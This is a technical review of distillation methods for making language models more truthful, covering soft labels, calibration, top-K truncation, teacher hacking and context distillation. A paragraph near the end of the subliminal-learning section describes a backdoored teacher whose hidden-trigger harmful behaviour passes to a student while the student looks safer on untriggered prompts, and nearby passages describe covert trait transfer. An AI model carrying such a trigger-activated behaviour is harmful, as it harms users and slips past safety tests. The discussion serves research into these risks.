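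The gradient of the unscaled KL is $(\pi_\tau-q_\tau)/\tau$. One factor of $1/\tau$ comes from dividing the logits. Another appears because softening brings the two distributions closer together. At high temperatures, the gradient for alternative $v$ is approximately

$$\frac{z_v-w_v}{N\tau^2}$$

where $z$ and $w$ are the student's and teacher's logits, each shifted to average zero, and $N$ is the number of alternatives.

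After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1. Training at a higher temperature doesn't by itself make the student less confident than the teacher. If the two distributions match at a temperature of 2, their logits differ only by a constant, so the distributions also match at 1. The training temperature matters when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, because it affects which differences the loss weights most heavily.

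Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted one parameter to suit the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

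The hard label can lead the student to give the true answer more probability than the teacher does. At a temperature of 1, the combined loss is lowest when the student matches a mixture of the hard label and the teacher's distribution, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. If the label is the true answer and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target in the gum example becomes 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the label.

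### Soft labels and hallucination

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that hard labels are one cause of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or unsupported statements. In their example, "The student did well in" could continue with "physics", "maths" or "arts", but a hard label gives one of these a probability of 1, which nothing in the sentence justifies. They also appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. A teacher model's soft label still gives the reasonable alternatives some probability, so a student model trained on it should be less prone to confident guesses.

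One weakness of this argument is that hard labels on many similar sentences already average out to a soft label. Another is that the example concerns missing context rather than facts. After "The capital of Australia is", near-certainty is justified, and a good teacher's soft label would hardly differ from the hard label. Soft labels also reflect the teacher's uncertainty rather than the student's. If a large teacher assigns high probability to an obscure date, its soft label trains a small student to do the same, whether or not the student can retain the date.

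Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on three student models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each paired with a larger teacher from the same family (13, 70 and 32 billion parameters, respectively). They fine-tuned each teacher on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses, then trained the students on it with and without the teacher's probabilities. They evaluated the students by having them summarise news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

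The table shows two automatic measures, both in per cent. Factual consistency uses a classifier that predicts whether the article supports the summary. Factual rate uses another classifier, based on how much the model attended to the article while writing. The distilled results use the highest teacher weight tested for each student.

| Student and articles | Consistency, labels only | Consistency, with teacher | Factual rate, labels only | Factual rate, with teacher |
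|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 | 87.7 | 94.8 | 93.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, XSUM | 73.8 | 76.2 | 91.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSUM | 79.2 | 80.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSUM | 76.0 | 77.6 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

Consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but factual rate fell in three. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. With a low teacher weight, Llama-3.1's consistency on CNN/Daily Mail fell slightly, from 93.5 to 93.3. The largest gain was for Llama-2 on XSUM, but that student also trained on answers written by the teacher, so soft labels may not have caused it.

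Nguyen and colleagues did no human evaluation. They illustrate the improvement with a summary of an article about a rugby player's transfer. The distilled model's summary mentions a "two-year contract", which they describe as a refinement, but the article text they print doesn't give the contract's length. More importantly, the experiment measures faithfulness to an article, so it provides no evidence about whether soft labels reduce false statements about the world.

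A comparison with self-training calls into question how much a stronger teacher helps. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. One version learned from 416 question-and-answer pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other from 416 pairs written by Llama-3-8B itself. The distillation used only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

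On 50 test questions, the share of claims that the manual supported was 0.912 for GPT-4o's student and 0.921 for the self-trained model. Three annotators judged 100 answers from each model and found hallucinations in 9 of the student's answers and 7 of the self-trained model's. On the larger set of 534 human-written questions, the student scored slightly higher (0.896 versus 0.888), but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o had corrected both training sets, so the self-trained model also relied partly on the stronger model.

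Lewis and colleagues suspect that training works better on text that is already likely under the student model. To test this, they built two mixtures, each with half its pairs from GPT-4o and half from Llama-3. One favoured pairs that were relatively familiar to Llama-3, and the other favoured unfamiliar ones. The familiar mixture scored 0.910 and the unfamiliar one 0.883, a significant difference. If they are right, a better teacher's answers can lose some of their advantage because they are unlike the student's own. Adding 100 examples where the model correctly responded that the passage didn't contain the answer helped more than either choice of teacher. With these examples, the self-trained model's share of good answers rose from 82% to 91%.

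### How the teacher's uncertainty reaches the student

Training on one written answer per question also discards the teacher's uncertainty. The gum teacher gives the myth a probability of 0.20, so about one sampled answer in five will be the myth, and training then uses it as a hard label. Matching the teacher's full probabilities avoids this by keeping the student's target for the myth at 0.20.

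Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. In another experiment, however, 20 students trained on identical teacher outputs varied slightly more than the teacher. Cui and Pei attribute this near-match to consistent supervision, but both groups of students learned from fixed answers, so it's unclear how general the narrowing is.

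They also tried several teacher answers per question. The average similarity between the students' answers and the correct ones rose from 0.319 with one answer to 0.346 with three and 0.353 with five. They describe this as less hallucination, but their similarity measure is a weak guide to truth. It compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and "Gum stays for seven years" and "gum does not stay for seven years" can have similar embeddings. Both models are very small and old by current standards.

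A teacher's probabilities can themselves be miscalibrated. Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FIRST*, found that fine-tuning on hard labels made models overconfident in their most likely token and underconfident in the next few. Students that learned from these models inherited the pattern. Shum and colleagues measured it with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

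$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen option. Confidence that a model states in words is a separate problem.

Their method stores the teacher's five most likely tokens at each position and adjusts their probabilities with a temperature that minimises ECE on a validation set. The student then learns the adjusted probabilities at a temperature of 1. The standard loss instead softens both models equally. Softening only the teacher makes the student less confident than the teacher. If the right temperature for the gum teacher were 2, the student would learn to give the true answer a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.70.

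The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 student with a 33-billion-parameter teacher. The models tested on CommonsenseQA had trained on questions from that dataset, while those tested on OpenBookQA had trained only on general instructions.

| Model | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.4 | 10.2 | 64.4 | 20.2 |
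| Student, hard labels | 79.9 | 11.8 | 43.4 | 21.9 |
| Student, teacher's top five | 78.9 | 9.4 | 39.8 | 18.1 |
| Student, adjusted top five | 80.8 | 2.9 | 47.2 | 7.1 |

Plain distillation improved calibration only a little and lowered accuracy on both tests. Most of the gain came from correcting the teacher's probabilities. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, however, this student's ECE was 4.0 with and without the correction. Shum and colleagues also tried taking a fixed amount of probability from the top token at every position and sharing it among the other four. On BoolQ, this raised ECE to 19.0, because a fixed amount is too much at some positions and too little at others. These models are now dated, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size.

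### Storing only the top K probabilities

Storing a teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, according to *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025). The usual way to save space is to keep only the $K$ most likely tokens at each position. Shum and colleagues had found that the top five held over 95% of the probability on average, so the discarded probability seems negligible.

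Truncating the teacher's distribution biases the target. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over thousands of others. Keeping the top three and rescaling gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. This multiplies each kept token's probability by 1.25 and sets every other token's probability to zero.

Leaving out the rescaling doesn't help. For a truncated forward KL, the gradient for the logit of token $i$ is

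$$\Big(\sum_{j\in K}q_j\Big)\pi_i-q_i$$

For a kept token, the gradient is zero when $\pi_i=q_i/0.8$, which gives the same 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. For a discarded token, $q_i$ counts as zero, so the gradient is always positive and training keeps lowering the token's probability. The student becomes overconfident in the tokens the teacher rates most likely and loses any true answer in the tail. The figure may also fall below its 95% average at the positions that matter most for truthfulness. Many tokens complete a word or phrase and are easy to predict, while the probability at the start of a name or date can be spread over many candidates.

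Anshumann and colleagues measured the damage from keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens by pre-training 300-million-parameter models with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The loss on ordinary text was 2.81 without distillation and 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution. It was 3.04 with the top 3 tokens, 2.87 with the top 12, and 2.82 with the top 25, so keeping 25 tokens or fewer was worse than having no teacher. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.6% with 3 tokens and 4.7% with 12, compared with 0.7% for full distillation. It took about 300 tokens to get close to the results of full distillation.

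To fix this, they sample from the teacher's distribution instead of truncating it. At each position, they draw tokens using the teacher's probabilities and set each token's target to its share of the draws. In the example, ten draws might produce the first token five times, the second three times, the third not at all, and two different tail tokens once each. The targets would then be 0.5, 0.3 and 0 for the first three tokens and 0.1 for each of the two tail tokens drawn. Individual targets are noisy, but their average over many draws is the teacher's distribution, so the expected gradient is also correct. With about 12 distinct tokens per position, the small students reached a loss of 2.75 and an ECE of 0.8%.

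The result held for a 3-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The loss was 2.50 with the top 12 tokens, 2.37 without distillation, 2.35 with sampling and 2.34 with the full distribution. But on a set of language-understanding tasks, the top-12 student scored 56.6, above the undistilled model's 55.6 and below the 57.5 with sampling. This may also explain why five tokens were enough for Shum and colleagues, whose tests asked the model to choose among a handful of options, so the tail hardly mattered. Sampling is the safer choice for open-ended answers.

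### False answers that the student inherits

A student that copies the teacher's distribution exactly also copies the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher in the gum example gives the true answer 0.20, the myth 0.70 and "I don't know" 0.10. Copying these probabilities would raise the base student's probability for the myth from 0.60 to 0.70, making the student more wrong and more confident. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since smoothing the probabilities doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes.

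A teacher's misconceptions may also affect the student's answers to questions outside the training set. In Hinton and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the student learned to recognise a digit it had never seen because the teacher's probabilities for other images contained information about that digit. The experiment didn't test whether misconceptions spread in the same way.

A correct label is the simplest remedy. At a temperature of 1, mixing the label into the bad teacher's probabilities with weight $\lambda$ gives the true answer a probability of $\lambda+0.20(1-\lambda)$ and the myth $0.70(1-\lambda)$, so the true answer is more probable than the myth only if $\lambda$ is greater than one third. At a weight of 0.1, the target is still 0.28 for the true answer and 0.63 for the myth. The low label weights that suit a reliable teacher are therefore too low for questions on which the teacher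 repeats a misconception.

Developers can instead drop the questions that the teacher answers wrongly, or give them less weight. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, looked for useful training signal in problems the teacher had failed to solve. They trained on the problems it had solved, then measured how this changed the probability of each token in the student's stored attempts at the unsolved problems. They used these changes to weight each attempt in the distillation loss. In mathematics and coding, this improved on the unweighted method by up to 2.7 percentage points. They did not test it on factual misconceptions, where finding the teacher's failures requires a reliable reference. Developers who have such a reference could also improve the target itself by showing the reference to the teacher.

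### Teacher hacking

Training for too long can move the student away from the truth even when the teacher is better than the student. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as training that keeps bringing the student closer to the teacher but takes it further from the true distribution. The simplest case is a student that is already better than its teacher. If a student gives the true gum answer a probability of 0.80 and then learns to match the teacher's 0.70, its distance from the teacher falls to zero, but its forward KL from a target that always gives the true answer rises from $-\log 0.80$, or 0.22, to $-\log 0.70$, or 0.36.

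To look for less obvious cases, Tiapkin and colleagues needed a known true distribution, so they used Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, as a stand-in and called it the oracle. The teacher and student were smaller T5 models. The researchers first trained both on a limited set of the oracle's answers, then had the student learn from the teacher on a much larger set of prompts. With this setup, they could measure the student's distance from both the oracle and the teacher.

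In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote summaries for 200,000 news articles, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on them for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Both distances were measured on prompts held out from training, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

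Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training. Using more varied prompts or a larger fixed set of teacher answers also reduced it. Someone without an oracle can watch for hacking by tracking the student's distance from the teacher on held-out prompts. This distance initially falls as a power of training time, and hacking appeared when it departed from that pattern. But none of these methods removes an error that the teacher makes consistently, because new answers to the gum question will contain the same myth at the same rate.

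Letting the student write the training text can also go wrong, because the text can become repetitive. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that during on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, the share of a model's outputs with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Once a phrase has appeared many times, teacher and student both predict that it will continue, so their distributions become similar. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions reduced the KL by a factor of 63. A falling KL on the student's own text can therefore mean that the text has become worse.

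### Subliminal learning

A student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that has no apparent connection with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a copy of the same original model on the result. When asked for its favourite animal, this student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

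Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the effect disappeared.

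The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The 50.4% came from using Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the figure fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but it can be strong. When they trained and tested with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, wolves appeared in up to 97.9% of answers. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether LoRA explains those results.

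Another remedy is to leave some tokens out of the loss. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait passes to the student through tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions, and that masking these tokens eliminated the effect. This works for number sequences, where the student doesn't need to learn the numbers. It is much less useful for truthfulness training. After "it" in the gum example, the teacher predicts "passes" and the student predicts "stays", so masking that token would remove the correction that training is meant to make.

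Checking that the teacher's answers are correct may not be enough either. *Imprinting: Knowledge Distillation Can Shift Student Behavior* (2026) examines whether students pick up a teacher's traits from its correct answers to science and mathematics questions. The teachers included one trained to accept harmful requests and one trained to avoid them. Each student learned from one teacher's correct answers to the same set of questions, with no harmful requests or refusals in the data.

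Deliberate tampering with the teacher is harder to detect. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher had a backdoor, meaning that it behaved harmfully when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Some of the distillation prompts contained the trigger. The student learned the harmful behaviour but became better at refusing harmful prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Limiting how strongly any one token could affect the loss delayed the transfer in some models but didn't reliably prevent it. The experiment concerned harmful requests, but a truthfulness test could likewise miss a backdoor that produced false answers if no test question contained the trigger.

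## Using the same model with extra information as the teacher

Language models often answer more accurately when the prompt contains a good instruction or a relevant document. A developer can use this to get a better training target without a stronger model. The teacher is a copy of the model with the extra text in its prompt, and the student is the same model without that text. This method is called context distillation, and the extra text is called the privileged context.

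### Context distillation step by step

Let $c$ be the context, $x$ a question, $p_0$ a frozen copy of the model and $\pi$ the student. The developer takes a text $y$, puts $c$ and $x$ in front of it, runs the frozen copy and records its next-token probabilities at every position. The student then processes the same question and text without $c$, and training reduces the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

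Suppose the extra context is the instruction "Answer accurately and don't repeat popular myths", and this raises the probability of "passes" after "it" from 0.33 to 0.60. The gradient is then −0.27 for "passes" and +0.27 for "stays". Teacher and student start with the same weights, so wherever the instruction makes no difference, their probabilities are equal and the gradient is zero. Using a different model as the teacher would also change the student's wording and style.

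Fine-tuning a model on the context itself has a different effect from putting that context in its prompt, as Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it will continue the pattern if someone begins it. Likewise, fine-tuning on an honesty instruction would mostly teach a model to write such instructions.

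### An honesty instruction

Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 invented conversations as the context, about 4,600 words in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a detailed recipe based on theirs. Half the training text came from the pre-training data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A 52-billion-parameter model processed this text after the prompt, and the researchers stored its 50 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Models of every size then learned from those probabilities.

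Askell and colleagues found that context distillation slightly improved the largest models' MC1 scores on TruthfulQA. Using TruthfulQA's own examples as the prompt helped much more, but that gain may partly reflect the style of the benchmark's answers, as with GRATH. When people compared the models in conversation, they preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something.

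An instruction to be honest changes how a model uses what it has already learned, but adds no facts. Askell and colleagues also worried that prompting could produce only "an honest-seeming facade", where a model sounds candid while falsely implying, for example, that it can book a flight.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 version of context distillation by Snell, Klein and Zhong. The model writes answers with the context in its prompt, then is fine-tuned without the context, using those answers as hard labels. This is easier to run but discards the teacher's probabilities.

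More recent work trains on the student's own text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student answer without the context, then minimise the reverse KL between student and teacher at each token of that answer, computed over the student's 256 most likely tokens. One of their contexts was a system prompt that earlier work had optimised for medical questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 multiple-choice questions from the MedMCQA dataset. The off-policy version used forward KL on text from the teacher.

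| Model | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between the two distillation methods for Llama-3.1-8B means little. The gains over the untrained models are much larger. The test is factual but only multiple-choice, and the prompt was written to improve medical answers rather than honesty.

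All the students also scored higher than the prompted models that taught them, although *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) had called the prompted model the theoretical upper limit of context distillation. A student that matched its teacher exactly would have the same accuracy, but training stops before that point, and a student that has practised on thousands of similar questions can differ from its teacher in a helpful way. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student in their mathematics and game experiments benefited from problems that the original model had never had access to. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy in those experiments, which gives trained models an advantage over an untrained one.

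Freezing the teacher also improved accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 56.8% on the medical questions with a frozen teacher, compared with 50.0% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the instability of a constantly changing target.

### A source document

A document in the teacher's prompt can supply facts that an instruction can't. If the model gives a person's true year of birth a probability of 0.001, telling it to be honest is unlikely to help much. With that person's biography in its prompt, the same model may give the year a probability close to 1. Adding a document therefore avoids the limit on targets built by reweighting the base model.

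The target is only as truthful as the document, though. A teacher that faithfully follows the leaflet about gum would put most of its probability on the myth. The teacher's text may also include phrases such as "according to the leaflet", which make no sense from a student without the leaflet. The developer also needs questions on which the document matters, because the teacher's and student's distributions are nearly the same on other questions.

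Zhao and colleagues mention one application, in-context editing (Qi et al., 2025), which puts a new fact in the teacher's prompt and trains the student to match the teacher's resulting distribution on text the student writes. In document-injection experiments more generally, the results also depend on the text used to compare the teacher and student.

### A verified answer

The most direct extra information to give the teacher is the correct answer. In Zhao and colleagues' On-Policy Self-Distillation, the teacher's prompt contains a problem, a reference solution, and an instruction to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher only computes next-token probabilities at each position in that attempt. Training minimises the forward KL from teacher to student, with the teacher frozen at its initial weights.

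Zhao and colleagues tested this only on mathematics. They trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems and evaluated them on problems from three competitions. They compared it with fine-tuning on the written solutions and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
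|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The improvement is clear for the smallest model. For the larger two, self-distillation beats GRPO only in the "best" column, which uses the highest test score each method reached on each competition at any point in training. However, self-distillation used much less compute, because it needed one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each.

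Fine-tuning on the solutions made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason less at test time. When they put the solution in the teacher's prompt instead, the student learned from its own longer attempts. But differences in style could still dominate the loss, because words that connect steps of reasoning often had a higher KL than numbers and operators. They therefore capped how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss at each position.

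These results may not carry over to factual questions, because the student can reuse the steps of a solution on other problems but can't reuse a date of birth.

### The model's own reasoning

A model that reasons at length before answering can also teach itself to answer immediately. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) used this in *GLiDE* to train decision models, which give probabilities for a list of options without writing any text. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 6,400 examples of reasoning that had led to the right answer. The model then reasoned about another 135,000 questions, and they recorded its probabilities for the options afterwards.

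Their target combines the teacher's probabilities with and without reasoning:

$$q=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(q_{\text{think}}+q_{\text{direct}}) & \text{if } \max_k q_{\text{direct}}(k)<0.8\\[2pt] q_{\text{direct}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss is 0.3 times the cross-entropy on the correct answer plus 0.7 times the forward KL to $q$. It is lowest when the model's distribution is 0.3 times the hard label plus 0.7 times $q$. Suppose reasoning about swallowed gum raises the teacher's probability for the true answer from 0.30 to 0.90.

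| Reply | Direct | After reasoning | Average | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It passes through you" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.720 |
| "It stays for seven years" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.228 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.053 |

With a threshold of 0.8, reasoning affects the target only if the direct answer was uncertain. If the teacher's direct answer gave the myth a probability of 0.85 and the truth 0.10, the reasoning would have no effect. Even with the label, the target would be 0.595 for the myth and 0.37 for the truth. This rule is therefore least able to fix confident misconceptions. In the last stage of training, Allahyar and colleagues added a check that replaced targets inconsistent with the correct answer, but its benefit was no larger than the variation between training runs.

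The finished 27-billion-parameter model ranked first of 225 on the Hugging Face Decision Index of 22 October 2026, a leaderboard with hidden test questions. The ranking doesn't show how much the soft targets contributed. In a comparison on 125,000 examples, replacing correct labels with soft targets raised accuracy from 88.4% to 89.2%, a gain that is also within the variation between runs. The tests included factual questions, but all of them were choice tasks. The model's expected calibration error was 2.0% overall and 7.5% on knowledge questions, the worst of the five areas that Allahyar and colleagues list.

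A model's reasoning from earlier problems can also serve as context for new ones, though perhaps not in raw form. When Ye and colleagues put Qwen3-8B's previous solutions in its prompt, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. When the model first turned those solutions into short general lessons, accuracy rose to 77.4%. Distilling the lessons into the model's weights raised it to 79.7%. The model wrote the lessons without reference answers, so a similar method on factual questions could turn its misconceptions into lessons.

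### Changing the model's activations or layers instead of its prompt

A developer can also create a better-informed teacher by intervening inside the model. Two methods from 2023 did this while the model was answering, and both raised TruthfulQA scores.

DoLa, by Chuang and colleagues, compares the next-token probabilities at the model's final layer with those at an earlier layer. It rests on the idea that factual information tends to appear in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises between the two is more likely to be right. Writing $q_N$ for the final layer's distribution and $q_M$ for the earlier one's, the new distribution is

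$$q_{\text{DoLa}}(v)\propto\frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}$$

for tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the highest, and zero for all others. After "it" in the gum example, the final layer gives "passes" 0.33 and "stays" 0.67. If the earlier layer gave them 0.10 and 0.90, the ratios are 3.33 and 0.74, and rescaling gives 0.82 and 0.18. The myth loses because it was even more likely earlier on. If the earlier layer had instead given 0.60 and 0.40, the same formula would have raised the myth to 0.75. DoLa improved the TruthfulQA scores of the original LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points.

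Inference-Time Intervention finds attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs distinguish true answers from false ones. It then shifts those outputs in the direction associated with truth as the model writes. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, this raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method found the directions using other questions from the same benchmark.

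Either method could supply a target, just as a context can. The developer would run a frozen copy of the model with the intervention on, record its probabilities, and train the ordinary model to match them. DoLa gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its target would need forward KL or some smoothing. No published study appears to have trained either method's altered probabilities into a model's weights with a KL loss. There is less reason to do so for Inference-Time Intervention, because its shift is constant and a developer can add it directly to the model's weights as a bias.

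LinEAS, which researchers at Apple published in 2025, also matches distributions, but of internal activations. It needs one set of texts with an unwanted property and another without it. It learns a scale and a shift for each activation, training all layers together, so that the activation's distribution on the first set resembles its distribution on the second. Suppose an activation averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 on myths, and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on true statements. The map $a\mapsto 0.5a+2$ gives the first set the mean and spread of the second. But matching activations doesn't specify a probability for any answer, so the model could still give the seven-year myth a higher probability than the true answer even if the activations matched perfectly. The main language experiments concerned toxic text rather than truthfulness.

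### When the student cannot tell the contexts apart

The same question can appear in training with different contexts, such as an encyclopedia article in one example and a forum post in another, and each context leads to a different teacher distribution. The student receives only the question, so its distribution over answers has to be the same in both cases.

Let context $c$ occur with frequency $w_c$ and lead to teacher distribution $q_c$. For forward KL, the average loss splits into two parts:

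$$\sum_c w_c D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_c\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_c w_c D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_c\,\|\,\bar q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \bar q(v)=\sum_c w_c\,q_c(v)$$

Only the last term depends on the student, and it is zero when $\pi=\bar q$. The student therefore learns the average of the teachers' distributions. For reverse KL, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\sum_c w_c D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q_c)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,g)-\log Z,\qquad g(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_c q_c(v)^{w_c}$$

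where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is lowest at $\pi=g$, the teachers' normalised geometric mean.

Suppose two contexts are equally common. With the first, the teacher assigns probability 0.99 to the true answer and 0.01 to the myth. With the second, it assigns 0.30 to the true answer and 0.70 to the myth. The arithmetic mean of the two distributions is (0.645, 0.355). The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.99\times0.30}=0.545$ and $\sqrt{0.01\times0.70}=0.084$, which rescale to about (0.867, 0.133).

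Reverse KL gives more influence to the confident teacher, because a probability near zero in one context makes the whole product small. In this example that favours the truth. If the confident context were instead a leaflet that repeated the myth, and the teachers gave the true answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.70, the student would give the true answer only 0.133 under reverse KL, compared with 0.355 under forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore riskier when some documents may be wrong.

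The loss can't reach zero in either case. Its minimum in the example is 0.317 for forward KL and 0.464 for reverse KL. Each update also uses only some of the contexts, so it moves the student towards the teachers for those contexts rather than the overall optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) cites work arguing that this gap causes privileged information to leak into the student.

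GLiDE's last training stage used a version of the geometric mean on purpose. Allahyar and colleagues raised the probabilities of several teachers to powers between 0 and 4, then multiplied the results. They fitted each teacher's power to correct answers for each type of task. This lets a reliable teacher count for more, but it requires a set of correct answers.

### Sampled demonstrations reduce diversity

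Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a form of self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt includes one of the student's own correct answers. The student generates several answers to a question, a checker finds the correct ones, and one of these is chosen at random for the teacher. The student's input doesn't indicate which answer was chosen, so reverse KL should move the student towards the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions given the different correct answers.

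They derive the optimal distribution for reverse KL with an added penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the base model $p_0$:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto p_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(y\mid c)}{p_0(y)}\right]\right)$$

The term in square brackets measures how much more likely answer $y$ becomes when the prompt contains demonstration $c$. With $\beta=0$, $p_0(y)$ cancels and the geometric mean remains.

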